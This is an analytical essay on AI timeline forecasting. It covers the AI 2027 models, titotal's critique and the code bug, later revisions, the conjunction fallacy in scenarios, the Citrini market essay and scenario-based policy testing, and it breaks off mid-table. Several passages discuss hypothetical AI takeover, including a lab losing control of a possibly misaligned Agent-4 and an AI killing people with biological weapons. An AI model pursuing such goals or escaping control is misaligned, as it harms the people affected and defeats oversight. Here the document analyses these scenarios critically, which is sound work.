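*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of the company's computing power.

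Their simpler method starts from METR's finding that the best public model in March 2025 had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours, while Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Lifland chose such a high number because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

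Getting from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings. The two forecasters assumed that a doubling takes 4.5 months, between METR's long-run seven months and the 3.5 months seen since 2024. If each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, *n* doublings take

$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

where T₀ is the length of the first doubling. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings stay the same length (exponential growth, in which case *t* is just *n*T₀), a 45% chance that each is 10% shorter (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that they get longer.

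This gives the time needed at the 2024 pace of progress, but the model assumes that AI will increasingly speed up the research. In Lifland's version, AI makes software research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. Software accounts for half of progress and computing power for the other half, which AI doesn't speed up. As the code ran it, the overall pace was

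$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1.1\left(\tfrac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}\right)$$

where *x* is the fraction of the distance covered so far. The pace rises from 1.05 to 4.75. Working through the steps with Lifland's central guesses gives these results, in months from March 2025:

| Step | Doublings stay at 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a 10-year horizon | 73 | 37 |
| Add 4 months to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 77 | 41 |
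| Let AI speed up the research | 40 | 21 |
| Subtract 1.2 months, because companies have better models than the public | 39 | 20 |
| Date of superhuman coder | June 2028 | November 2026 |

The authors' own code, with every input at its median, gives September 2028 and January 2027. They ran it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs to get a range. Lifland's median for this method was August 2027.

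The shape of the curve moves the date by about a year and a half. Lifland argues in the AXRP interview that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks someone who can handle a hundred-year project needs few extra skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many new skills. The first argument is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it fits a bend in 2053 as well as one in 2027. To estimate the timing, Lifland relied mainly on his intuitions about which jumps are harder and gave a little weight to fitting past data.

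Lifland's preferred method, called benchmarks and gaps, starts when AI reaches the top score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds up the time needed to overcome the obstacles between that test and real work. Lifland's central guesses, in months at the 2024 pace, were 18 for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for juggling several projects, 1.7 for specialist skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had missed, for a total of 42.5. Guesses from FutureSearch's forecasters totaled about 75 months, and the largest disagreement was over feedback, which they put at 18 months. Readers can see from this list where the two forecasts differ, but no existing benchmark could determine which is right.

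### From automated coding to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed up the work. They thought a superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

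If people would need *Y* years for a stretch of research, and AI's speed-up rises smoothly from *a* to *b* over that stretch, it takes

$$\frac{Y}{\ln(b/a)}\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

years. Their central guesses then give:

| Stretch | Years for people alone | Speed-up, start to end | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
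| From there to an AI vastly better at research than anyone | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |
| Total | 118 | | 10.3 |

The published simulation, which also allows for uncertainty, takes a median of about a year to reach superintelligence. Starting from March 2027, it gets there in April 2028, four months later than in the story.

More than a century of research fits into ten months only because the speed-up keeps rising. If it stayed at 25x, the last 114 years of work would take about four and a half years. The human-only estimates are also very uncertain. The 80% range for the 95-year stretch runs from 2.4 years to a million years, which amounts to saying that the length is unknown. This part of the model is useful for showing what a one-year takeoff requires, but it is weak evidence that one will happen.

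### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after going through the timelines code, which was only about 300 lines long.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. However large *n* gets, the formula for *t* never exceeds T₀/α, which is 45 months with the authors' numbers. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by December 2028 from any starting point. A Reddit user tested this by changing the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The likeliest date for a superhuman coder stayed in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. In the 10%-shorter column above, this absurd change adds 36 doublings but delays the 10-year horizon by only about eight months.

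Lifland answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means the program can't warn users when their inputs make no sense together.

titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the 11 data points about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. This seems to me the most damaging of the objections, because it applies to any curve, including a more sensible one.

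titotal also ran the speed-up formula back to 2022 and found that it implied AI progress had become about 66% faster since then, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI was 3–30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that explains this. They had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the speed-up above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended formula gives a speed-up of 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The intended formula also never falls below 1, so it can't produce titotal's result for 2022. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug made their median about nine months earlier. In the worked example, fixing it moves the dates to April 2029 and April 2027.

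titotal also found that the code never used the curve that the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had typed in their own dates for the top score, and Jurkovic's likeliest date fell outside the curve's 80% range. Finally, a graph that the authors had shared as the forecast of *AI 2027* didn't come from the model at all. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. When Lifland plotted real simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph didn't represent them.

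### The reply, and whether review should have come first

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. They promised to correct the graph and to explain that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. They also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth after titotal showed that, if valid, it supported the opposite conclusion. But they still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that theirs was the least bad timelines model available. Lifland at first doubted that the critique would change their median much, then added that it plausibly could.

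They disagree more deeply about what to do when there are no data. titotal thinks that a complicated model must justify its complexity, and that this one had far more adjustable numbers than 11 data points could support. Lifland wants a best guess for every factor that matters. He has a point, because leaving out AI's effect on research amounts to guessing that it is zero. But guesses should be clearly labelled, and several readers had taken the forecast for a straightforward extrapolation of trends. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned some inputs to fit his beliefs without meaning to. In December 2025 the authors added a notice to both supplements saying that the forecasts rely substantially on intuitive judgment.

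Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title, and thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. titotal worried most that people were basing life decisions on a shoddy model, and one reader asked what better model they should use instead.

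People also argued about whether the authors should have obtained a proper review before publishing. One defender said that drafts had circulated very widely as shared documents and that technical disagreements had received a lot of attention. Another participant suspected that Cotra's biological anchors report had received better feedback. Over 100 people commented on *AI 2027*, but some saw only parts of it, and the bug remained. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier attempt to use the code with the superexponential curve switched off because it looked suspicious. That attempt still didn't uncover several of the problems that titotal found.

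This partly supports Cowen's faith in referees, but only if the referees run the code, and many don't. Publishing the code and paying people to find errors did eventually lead to corrections, but almost a million people had visited the website within weeks of its launch, and far fewer will have read the corrections.

### The December 2025 model

The authors had started revising before titotal's critique appeared. In May 2025 Lifland changed the time-horizon method to account better for diminishing returns to research, which alone delayed the method's median by 13 months. Together with smaller changes, this moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Making α uncertain instead of fixing it at 10% added only one month.

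*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a full replacement, the AI Futures Model. It uses the Automated Coder as its main milestone, which doesn't require AI to be 30 times as fast. The time horizon now has a single job, which is to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Effective compute, E, is the computing power used in training, C, multiplied by software efficiency, S. The horizon grows with E instead of with the calendar, so the forecast slows down if investment dries up and speeds up if AI helps with research. The central equations are

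$$E = C\,S, \qquad S' = S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X$$

X is the rate at which the company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and computing power. Extra coders can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. T is research taste, which METR's simpler model leaves out. β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI has taken over the research, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether better AI improves taste faster than ideas run out. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If nothing else changes, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes

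$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m\,-\,1}$$

times as long as the one before. In Lifland's median case β is about 0.315 and *m* about 0.248, so *b* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If *m* rose above 0.315, doublings would get shorter and progress would run away until it approached physical limits. That happens in 38% of his simulations. The old takeoff model had *b* at about 0.7. The authors estimated *m* from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures, because nobody had measured research taste directly, so a modest error in a rough estimate could turn a slowing takeoff into an explosive one.

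With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of these five years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can code on its own, which includes fixing the bug and adding the missing diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another, and new estimates of the remaining inputs added roughly one more. Most of the delay therefore came from fixing the model, and relatively little from news about AI. In April 2025, Lifland had put his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the old model's date, in case the model contained mistakes.

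The choice of growth curve still matters a great deal. Kokotajlo's version of the new model reaches the Automated Coder in 2029 if growth is superexponential and in 2034 if it is exponential. METR found that the model's conclusions held up fairly well when it was simplified, so titotal's worry about complexity looks less serious than it did. But the simpler model has the same feedback loop, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the loop itself.

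### The 2026 updates

Newspapers reported the December model as a retreat from a confident prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Several compared the old mode with the new median, and some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project responded with a history of both men's medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
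|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Headlines reported a delay of two to four years. Lifland's median had moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, as AI exceeded his expectations and he worked on the first model.

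The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason this time was evidence that METR had revised its time-horizon measurements and that new models had stayed on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, the lower requirement brings his forecast forward by at most about six months, so the new doubling time would still produce most of the shift in his median without it.

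In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead tackled the weakest part of the model, which was the guess about what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. They added two other ways to set the milestone. One uses the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. They assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the months remaining are

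$$d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028.

The target is much less uncertain than a time horizon that could be anywhere from a month to a millennium, but the starting point is now uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the speed-up. The formula gives autumn 2027 if the starting value is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04. Better measurements could narrow this gap within months.

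The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The authors extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company with an Automated Coder to have, and that revenue figure is again a guess.

For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been biased anyway. Overall, their timelines became slightly shorter. Takeoff became somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time it takes to retrain an AI with improved methods. They also said their dates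 assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who agrees with every input but expects regulation to slow development would therefore expect later dates.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have kept changing. In his debate with Erdil, he favoured 2027 for full automation of AI research, which is earlier than his April median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had published no timelines update since August, so critics can't yet tell which of his inputs changed.

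## Why a detailed scenario can seem likelier than it is

Most readers of *AI 2027* presumably read the story and never opened the code. Correcting the code doesn't help with a problem that any detailed story has. Each added detail could turn out differently, so it makes the whole story less likely. But it can also make the story easier to picture, and readers tend to take that as a sign that the story will happen.

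For any two events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

because whenever both happen, B happens. This is true whether or not one event causes the other. People break the rule so regularly that psychologists have a name for the mistake, the conjunction fallacy.

### How extra detail raises people's estimates

In the classic experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

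To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman told another group that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist version likelier. When a further group could win $10 by betting on one of the two descriptions, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, though 36% still made the mistake.

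The steps of a scenario usually explain one another, whereas Linda's politics don't explain her job. In another of the experiments, which is closer to a scenario, 58% of students thought that a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the extra detail was instead that an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, only 29% judged the combination more likely. This detail was just as likely as the original one, but it didn't help to explain the heart attack.

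Professional forecasters made the same error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average chance of 0.47% that this would happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. In a similar test, students put the chance of a flood drowning over 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the short one as "suspension but no invasion".

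Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge the chance that both happen. An invasion of Poland was unlikely, but it might well have led to a diplomatic break, and the fairly high probability of that second step raises people's estimate for the whole story.

The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. A forecaster who had never thought of Poland might have been right to raise the estimate for a diplomatic break after hearing about a possible invasion. Readers can legitimately learn from a scenario that a route to an outcome exists, but they make a mistake if they give that route a higher probability than the outcome itself.

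### Imagining as a way of estimating

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a way for it to happen. In one of their examples, two men reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men expected to miss their flights and did, but 96% of students said the second man would be more upset. It's easier to imagine him catching his flight, because he needed to arrive only five minutes earlier.

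On this account, a story seems likely if each event follows easily from the last. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest step than on the number of steps. They also suspected that people overrate stories that depend on dramatic events and underrate slow change. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a theft, a leak and a vote. Readers might underrate a slower future, in which companies hand over one more routine decision to AI each month until nobody can easily take those decisions back. Kahneman and Tversky offered these ideas as promising hypotheses and had not tested them.

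Before he studied superforecasters, Tetlock tested something similar on political experts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up. When asked only about the possible outcomes, the experts gave probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

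The effect was worst among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. In this exercise the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09, and when they had to scale them back to 1, they didn't return to their original answers. Their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post on the same chapter, which also covers an exercise on Japan's economy, the experts had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, and foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, says that estimates were inflated more for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and more as the scenarios became more detailed. LeCompte calls the evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy limited, which seems fair because it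 covers only a couple of topics.

A scenario's writers may be most at risk from this effect because they spend far longer imagining it than any reader does. The *AI 2027* team were specialists who spent over a year on a story of rapid change. In that time, Lifland's median moved earlier by seven years, as one would expect from Tetlock's result. But Kokotajlo's moved later by a year, and AI also improved a lot over the period, so it's impossible to say how much the writing contributed.

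### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%. A reader who judges the scenario by its weakest step will estimate its chance at near 90%. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

The steps of an AI scenario are usually correlated. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, each step has a 99% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has an 81% chance. Each step then has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is 51%, compared with 35% if the steps were independent, because the conditions that make one step happen tend to make the others happen too.

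Several routes may also lead to the outcome. If three separate ten-step routes each have a 35% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65³, or about 72%. But real routes tend to share steps. For example, almost every route to an AI takeover requires someone to build a very capable AI.

| Assumption (every step has a 90% chance) | Chance |
|---|---|
| One route, ten independent steps | 35% |
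| One route, steps share a common cause as above | 51% |
| One route, steps always happen or fail together | 90% |
| Three separate routes to the same outcome | 72% |
| Three routes that share their first five steps | 55% |

The last two rows give the chance of the outcome. Each route still has a 35% chance, so adding routes is no reason to believe any one of them more.

Correlation between steps can also lower a scenario's probability. If AIs cause a public scandal early on, governments become more likely to regulate them, so multiplying the separate chances of a scandal and of no regulation overstates the chance of both. In an extreme case, ten steps that each have a 90% chance might never all happen together.

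Critics who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps need to check whether each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith's six figures were, so they already allow for correlation and he was right to multiply them. But conditional probabilities are easy to misjudge. In the example with the common cause, the first step has a 90% chance, and the tenth has about a 96% chance if the first nine succeed, because research is then probably easy to automate. Someone who uses 90% for all ten steps gets 35% instead of the correct 51%. A critic can make almost any scenario look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting to raise the probabilities of the later ones.

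### Does this refute AI 2027?

A common objection to *AI 2027* is that it combines plausible steps into an implausible whole. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post, makes roughly this objection, calling the scenario unlikely but its basic elements "all individually plausible". The objection is clearly right about the story exactly as written, because the full story can't be likelier than any one of its parts, and Lifland thought the AIs' particular set of goals was unlikely on its own.

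Every detailed account of the next few years is very unlikely, including the undramatic ones. Any particular 13-card bridge hand has about a one in 635 billion chance of being dealt, yet players always get some hand. *AI 2027* is a sample from the range of futures its authors consider possible, and the range could be right even though the sample is improbable. But readers can learn very little about the range from one sample. A beginner who sees a single bridge hand with three aces can't tell how often that happens. Authors also choose which scenario to show, whereas cards are dealt at random.

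People who worry about AI are mostly concerned with a broader outcome, such as humans losing control, which could happen even if many details are wrong. To find out which details matter, readers can change one and see whether the ending still follows. If China never steals the model, the company still has American rivals a few months behind, so it might race anyway. If AI can't speed up research much, superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027. If the AIs' goals turn out to be good, the race ending no longer follows, whatever the date.

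The date matters more to some readers than to others. *The AI 2027 Scenario* suggests adding 20 years and asks whether that makes anyone feel much better. Someone who thinks the danger comes from AI's nature may say no, but someone who thinks it comes from a lack of time to prepare should feel considerably better. The paper accepts that more time would help people look for fixes.

Writing the story step by step also lets a critic identify the step that fails. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) leaves aside whether AI will advance that fast and disputes the part in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. It argues that the story gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the story, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world that can do this should also be able to filter its air and detect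 new viruses.

The essay roughly estimates the effect of such defences. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by 3, and strengthening immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would have passed to 15 others would reach fewer than one on average and die out. The author doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but thinks an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

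This argument also depends on three conditions holding together. There must be local authorities outside the AI's control, defences that the AI can't hack all at once, and a public that the AI hasn't persuaded to give up on defending itself. The author admits that the first could go either way. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, all three would hold about a third of the time. Still, the critique makes the disagreement much more specific. If the essay is right, spreading defensive technology widely makes people safer, and helping one well-meaning company get far ahead may make them less safe. The author also warns against acting as if the details of either account were nearly certain.

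### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. It had a large influence, whether or not its story was likely to come true. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the plot. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. People who have lost well-paid jobs default on their mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%.

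On the Monday the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the primary reason, although its authors had said clearly that it wasn't a prediction. TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, and agreed that these had also hurt the market. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

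Even if the essay had caused the whole fall, investors needn't have thought its scenario likely. If the crisis would cut share prices by 38%, investors who raised its probability from 1% to 3.6% would have lowered prices by about 1%, a noticeable fall, while still thinking the crisis very unlikely. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to sell.

Readership is no better as a measure of probability. Fortune (2026) reported that an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans, had drawn 85 million views on X in less than a month. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) complains that the media make a similar mistake when they cover AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack, treating the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. The rehearsals are weak evidence, since companies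 presumably don't prepare for things they consider impossible, but repeated reports of them add no further evidence.

Judging how likely the Citrini scenario was required examining its steps, which Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities did within days. According to Lichtenberg, Flight pointed to job postings for software engineers, which were up 11% on the year before. This counts against the essay's claim that such jobs were already collapsing, but it is weak evidence about 2028. A better argument concerns the step from layoffs to a collapse in spending. Money that companies save on wages goes to shareholders, suppliers, the government or customers who pay lower prices. For the economy to spiral downwards as described, wages would have to collapse and the people who received the profits would have to spend none of them. Flight also argued that rapid automation would push up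 the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.

A milder version of the worry is still plausible despite these objections. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to Engels' pause, a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI without a mortgage crisis or market crash. A reader who rejects the essay because the spiral seems wrong may still have reason to worry about wages.

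### What writers can do

Authors can state the probability they give each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and separately state the probability of the broad outcome. Tetlock's results suggest that they should settle on the outcome's probability before they start writing. Comparing the two can then reveal a mistake. If an author gives each of ten steps a 90% probability, the full scenario has a probability of about 35%. If the author also gives the outcome 60%, the remaining 25 percentage points must come from other routes to it, which the author should be able to describe.

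Authors can also say which details the outcome depends on. *AI 2027* could mark the automation of research as essential and the leak to the *New York Times* as, perhaps, incidental. Otherwise a critic may refute a detail the authors never cared about, or a supporter may count a lucky guess about an irrelevant detail as a success.

Publishing several scenarios helps only if they differ on something important. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same history until the committee votes, so they can't show what happens if AI research speeds up much less than the scenario assumes. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios cover that possibility. At least one scenario in a set should probably be about slow, undramatic change, since people seem likely to underestimate how likely it is.

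More scenarios also give readers more chances to inflate their estimates, as Tetlock's experts did. Authors who attach probabilities should divide 100% among the scenarios and "none of these", which may well deserve the largest share. If the aim is only to prepare, they can leave the probabilities out. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for plausible and consequential AI scenarios, as governments plan for another attack like 9/11, without first agreeing on how likely they are.

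## What a model needs in order to help policymakers

A model can be accurate and still be of little use to a government. A minister who knew that AI would take over AI research in 2029 still couldn't tell whether to license AI companies, subsidise chip factories, negotiate with China or leave everything alone, because the date doesn't show which of these would change what happens next. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts.

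In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test that starts from the policy instead of the date. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and to notice where the scenario runs into trouble. Even one page is better than nothing. Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good, but the lack of such a scenario is a reasonable ground for rejecting one, just as a client can reasonably reject a builder who has no blueprints or structural calculations. The essay lists common ways for these scenarios to fail, and much of what a useful model must contain follows from that list.

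### Mechanism, actors, order and decisions

Without a causal mechanism, a government tends to copy whatever worked last time. For example, it might plan retraining courses for office workers because earlier automation made countries richer and displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs. Writing this plan out as a scenario requires explaining what the workers would retrain for. If AI can do all knowledge work, they might move to manual jobs, but automated researchers may then also work out how to build good robots. The essay concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, which is somewhat hasty. A 50-year-old accountant who becomes an electrician could work for another fifteen years if robots take that long to arrive, but only two if they arrive by then. The mechanism does show that the policy depends on progress in robotics.

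Some proposals have no mechanism. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" sounds good, but its supporters may not have decided which countries would vote, what they would vote on, or who would keep the computers. The essay calls such phrases "applause lights".

A model also needs named actors who follow their incentives. Otherwise a government may pass a rule that works only if nobody tries to get round it. For example, countries that sign a treaty to slow down AI would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways to cheat. The essay suggests asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. One reader objected that this fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls, the reader thought, came from ego or whim. The essay allows for irrational actors but says the model's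 author should explain why they behave as they do. A model that treats "the United States" as one rational actor probably wouldn't meet that standard.

The order of events matters because a policy can arrive too late. The AI Futures Project's staff wanted their next scenario to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While drafting it, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and the programme became one of their actual policy priorities. Exact dates matter less, but a government needs rough ones to judge whether its preparations will be finished in time.

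Finally, a model should show where a decision changes the outcome. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. These choices lead to very different futures, and a government that hasn't chosen between them can spend a great deal on a lead without knowing how to use it.

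### Testing a liability law

The essay's most contentious example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. Strict liability should make a company more careful, because the company has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026, and 2027 then unfolds as in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using an AI called Agent-4 internally to speed up its research 50-fold, but isn't sure that Agent-4 is aligned. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4. If it shuts Agent-4 down, its research slows sharply and DeepCent takes the lead. The law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it hardly affects this choice, because Agent-4 has no customers who could sue and courts couldn't collect damages after an AI takeover.

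Even if the courts survive, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose only $10 billion, so the law gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have.

A supporter of the law can reply that it is meant to prevent misuse, such as criminals using a public model to attack hospitals. In that future the courts still work and the company can pay for much of the damage, so it has a good reason to add safeguards before release. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and agrees that a law can be worthwhile even if it solves only part of the problem. It suggests testing a smaller measure like this by adding it to the future one expects by default. If nothing changes, it suggests looking for a future in which the measure matters, then asking how likely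 that future is and how much the default had to change to reach it.

The reply seems right, and it limits what the example can prove. The liability law fails because the AI Futures Project tested it on the project's own scenario. A treaty with China to delay superintelligence might look just as irrelevant in a scenario about hospital attacks. The example is a fair criticism only of people who expect a race to build misaligned AI and still propose liability as their answer, and those are the people the essay is about.

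The essay lists several drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario can't easily express probabilities, such as a 38% chance that the government nationalises AI. It also doesn't show which details matter, so readers may argue about trivia, and busy officials may not have time to read it. Writing a scenario can make its writers too confident, or too attached to one future. The essay recommends notes, a short list of principles, outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting points.

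Language models could reduce the work this kind of testing takes. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Julia Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite short stories about harms from AI, such as political manipulation, as if governments, schools or companies had taken various measures. Another model, tuned to match ordinary people's ratings, then scored how much less severe the harm seemed. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in over two billion ways, far too many for people to assess. But the method measures only perceived improvement, and each rewritten story assumes that the measures reduced the harm to some degree, which is the assumption scenario scrutiny is meant to test.

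### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if another event or policy occurs. Governments need these forecasts because a policy can seem effective in a story and still barely change the probability of an outcome. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They think senior officials will have to insist on this analysis because it is rarely done otherwise.

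Such forecasts are easy to misread, because governments often act when things are already going badly. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and Congress is more likely to pass a safety law if it is dangerous:

| | Chance the law passes | Chance of a serious accident without the law | Chance with the law |
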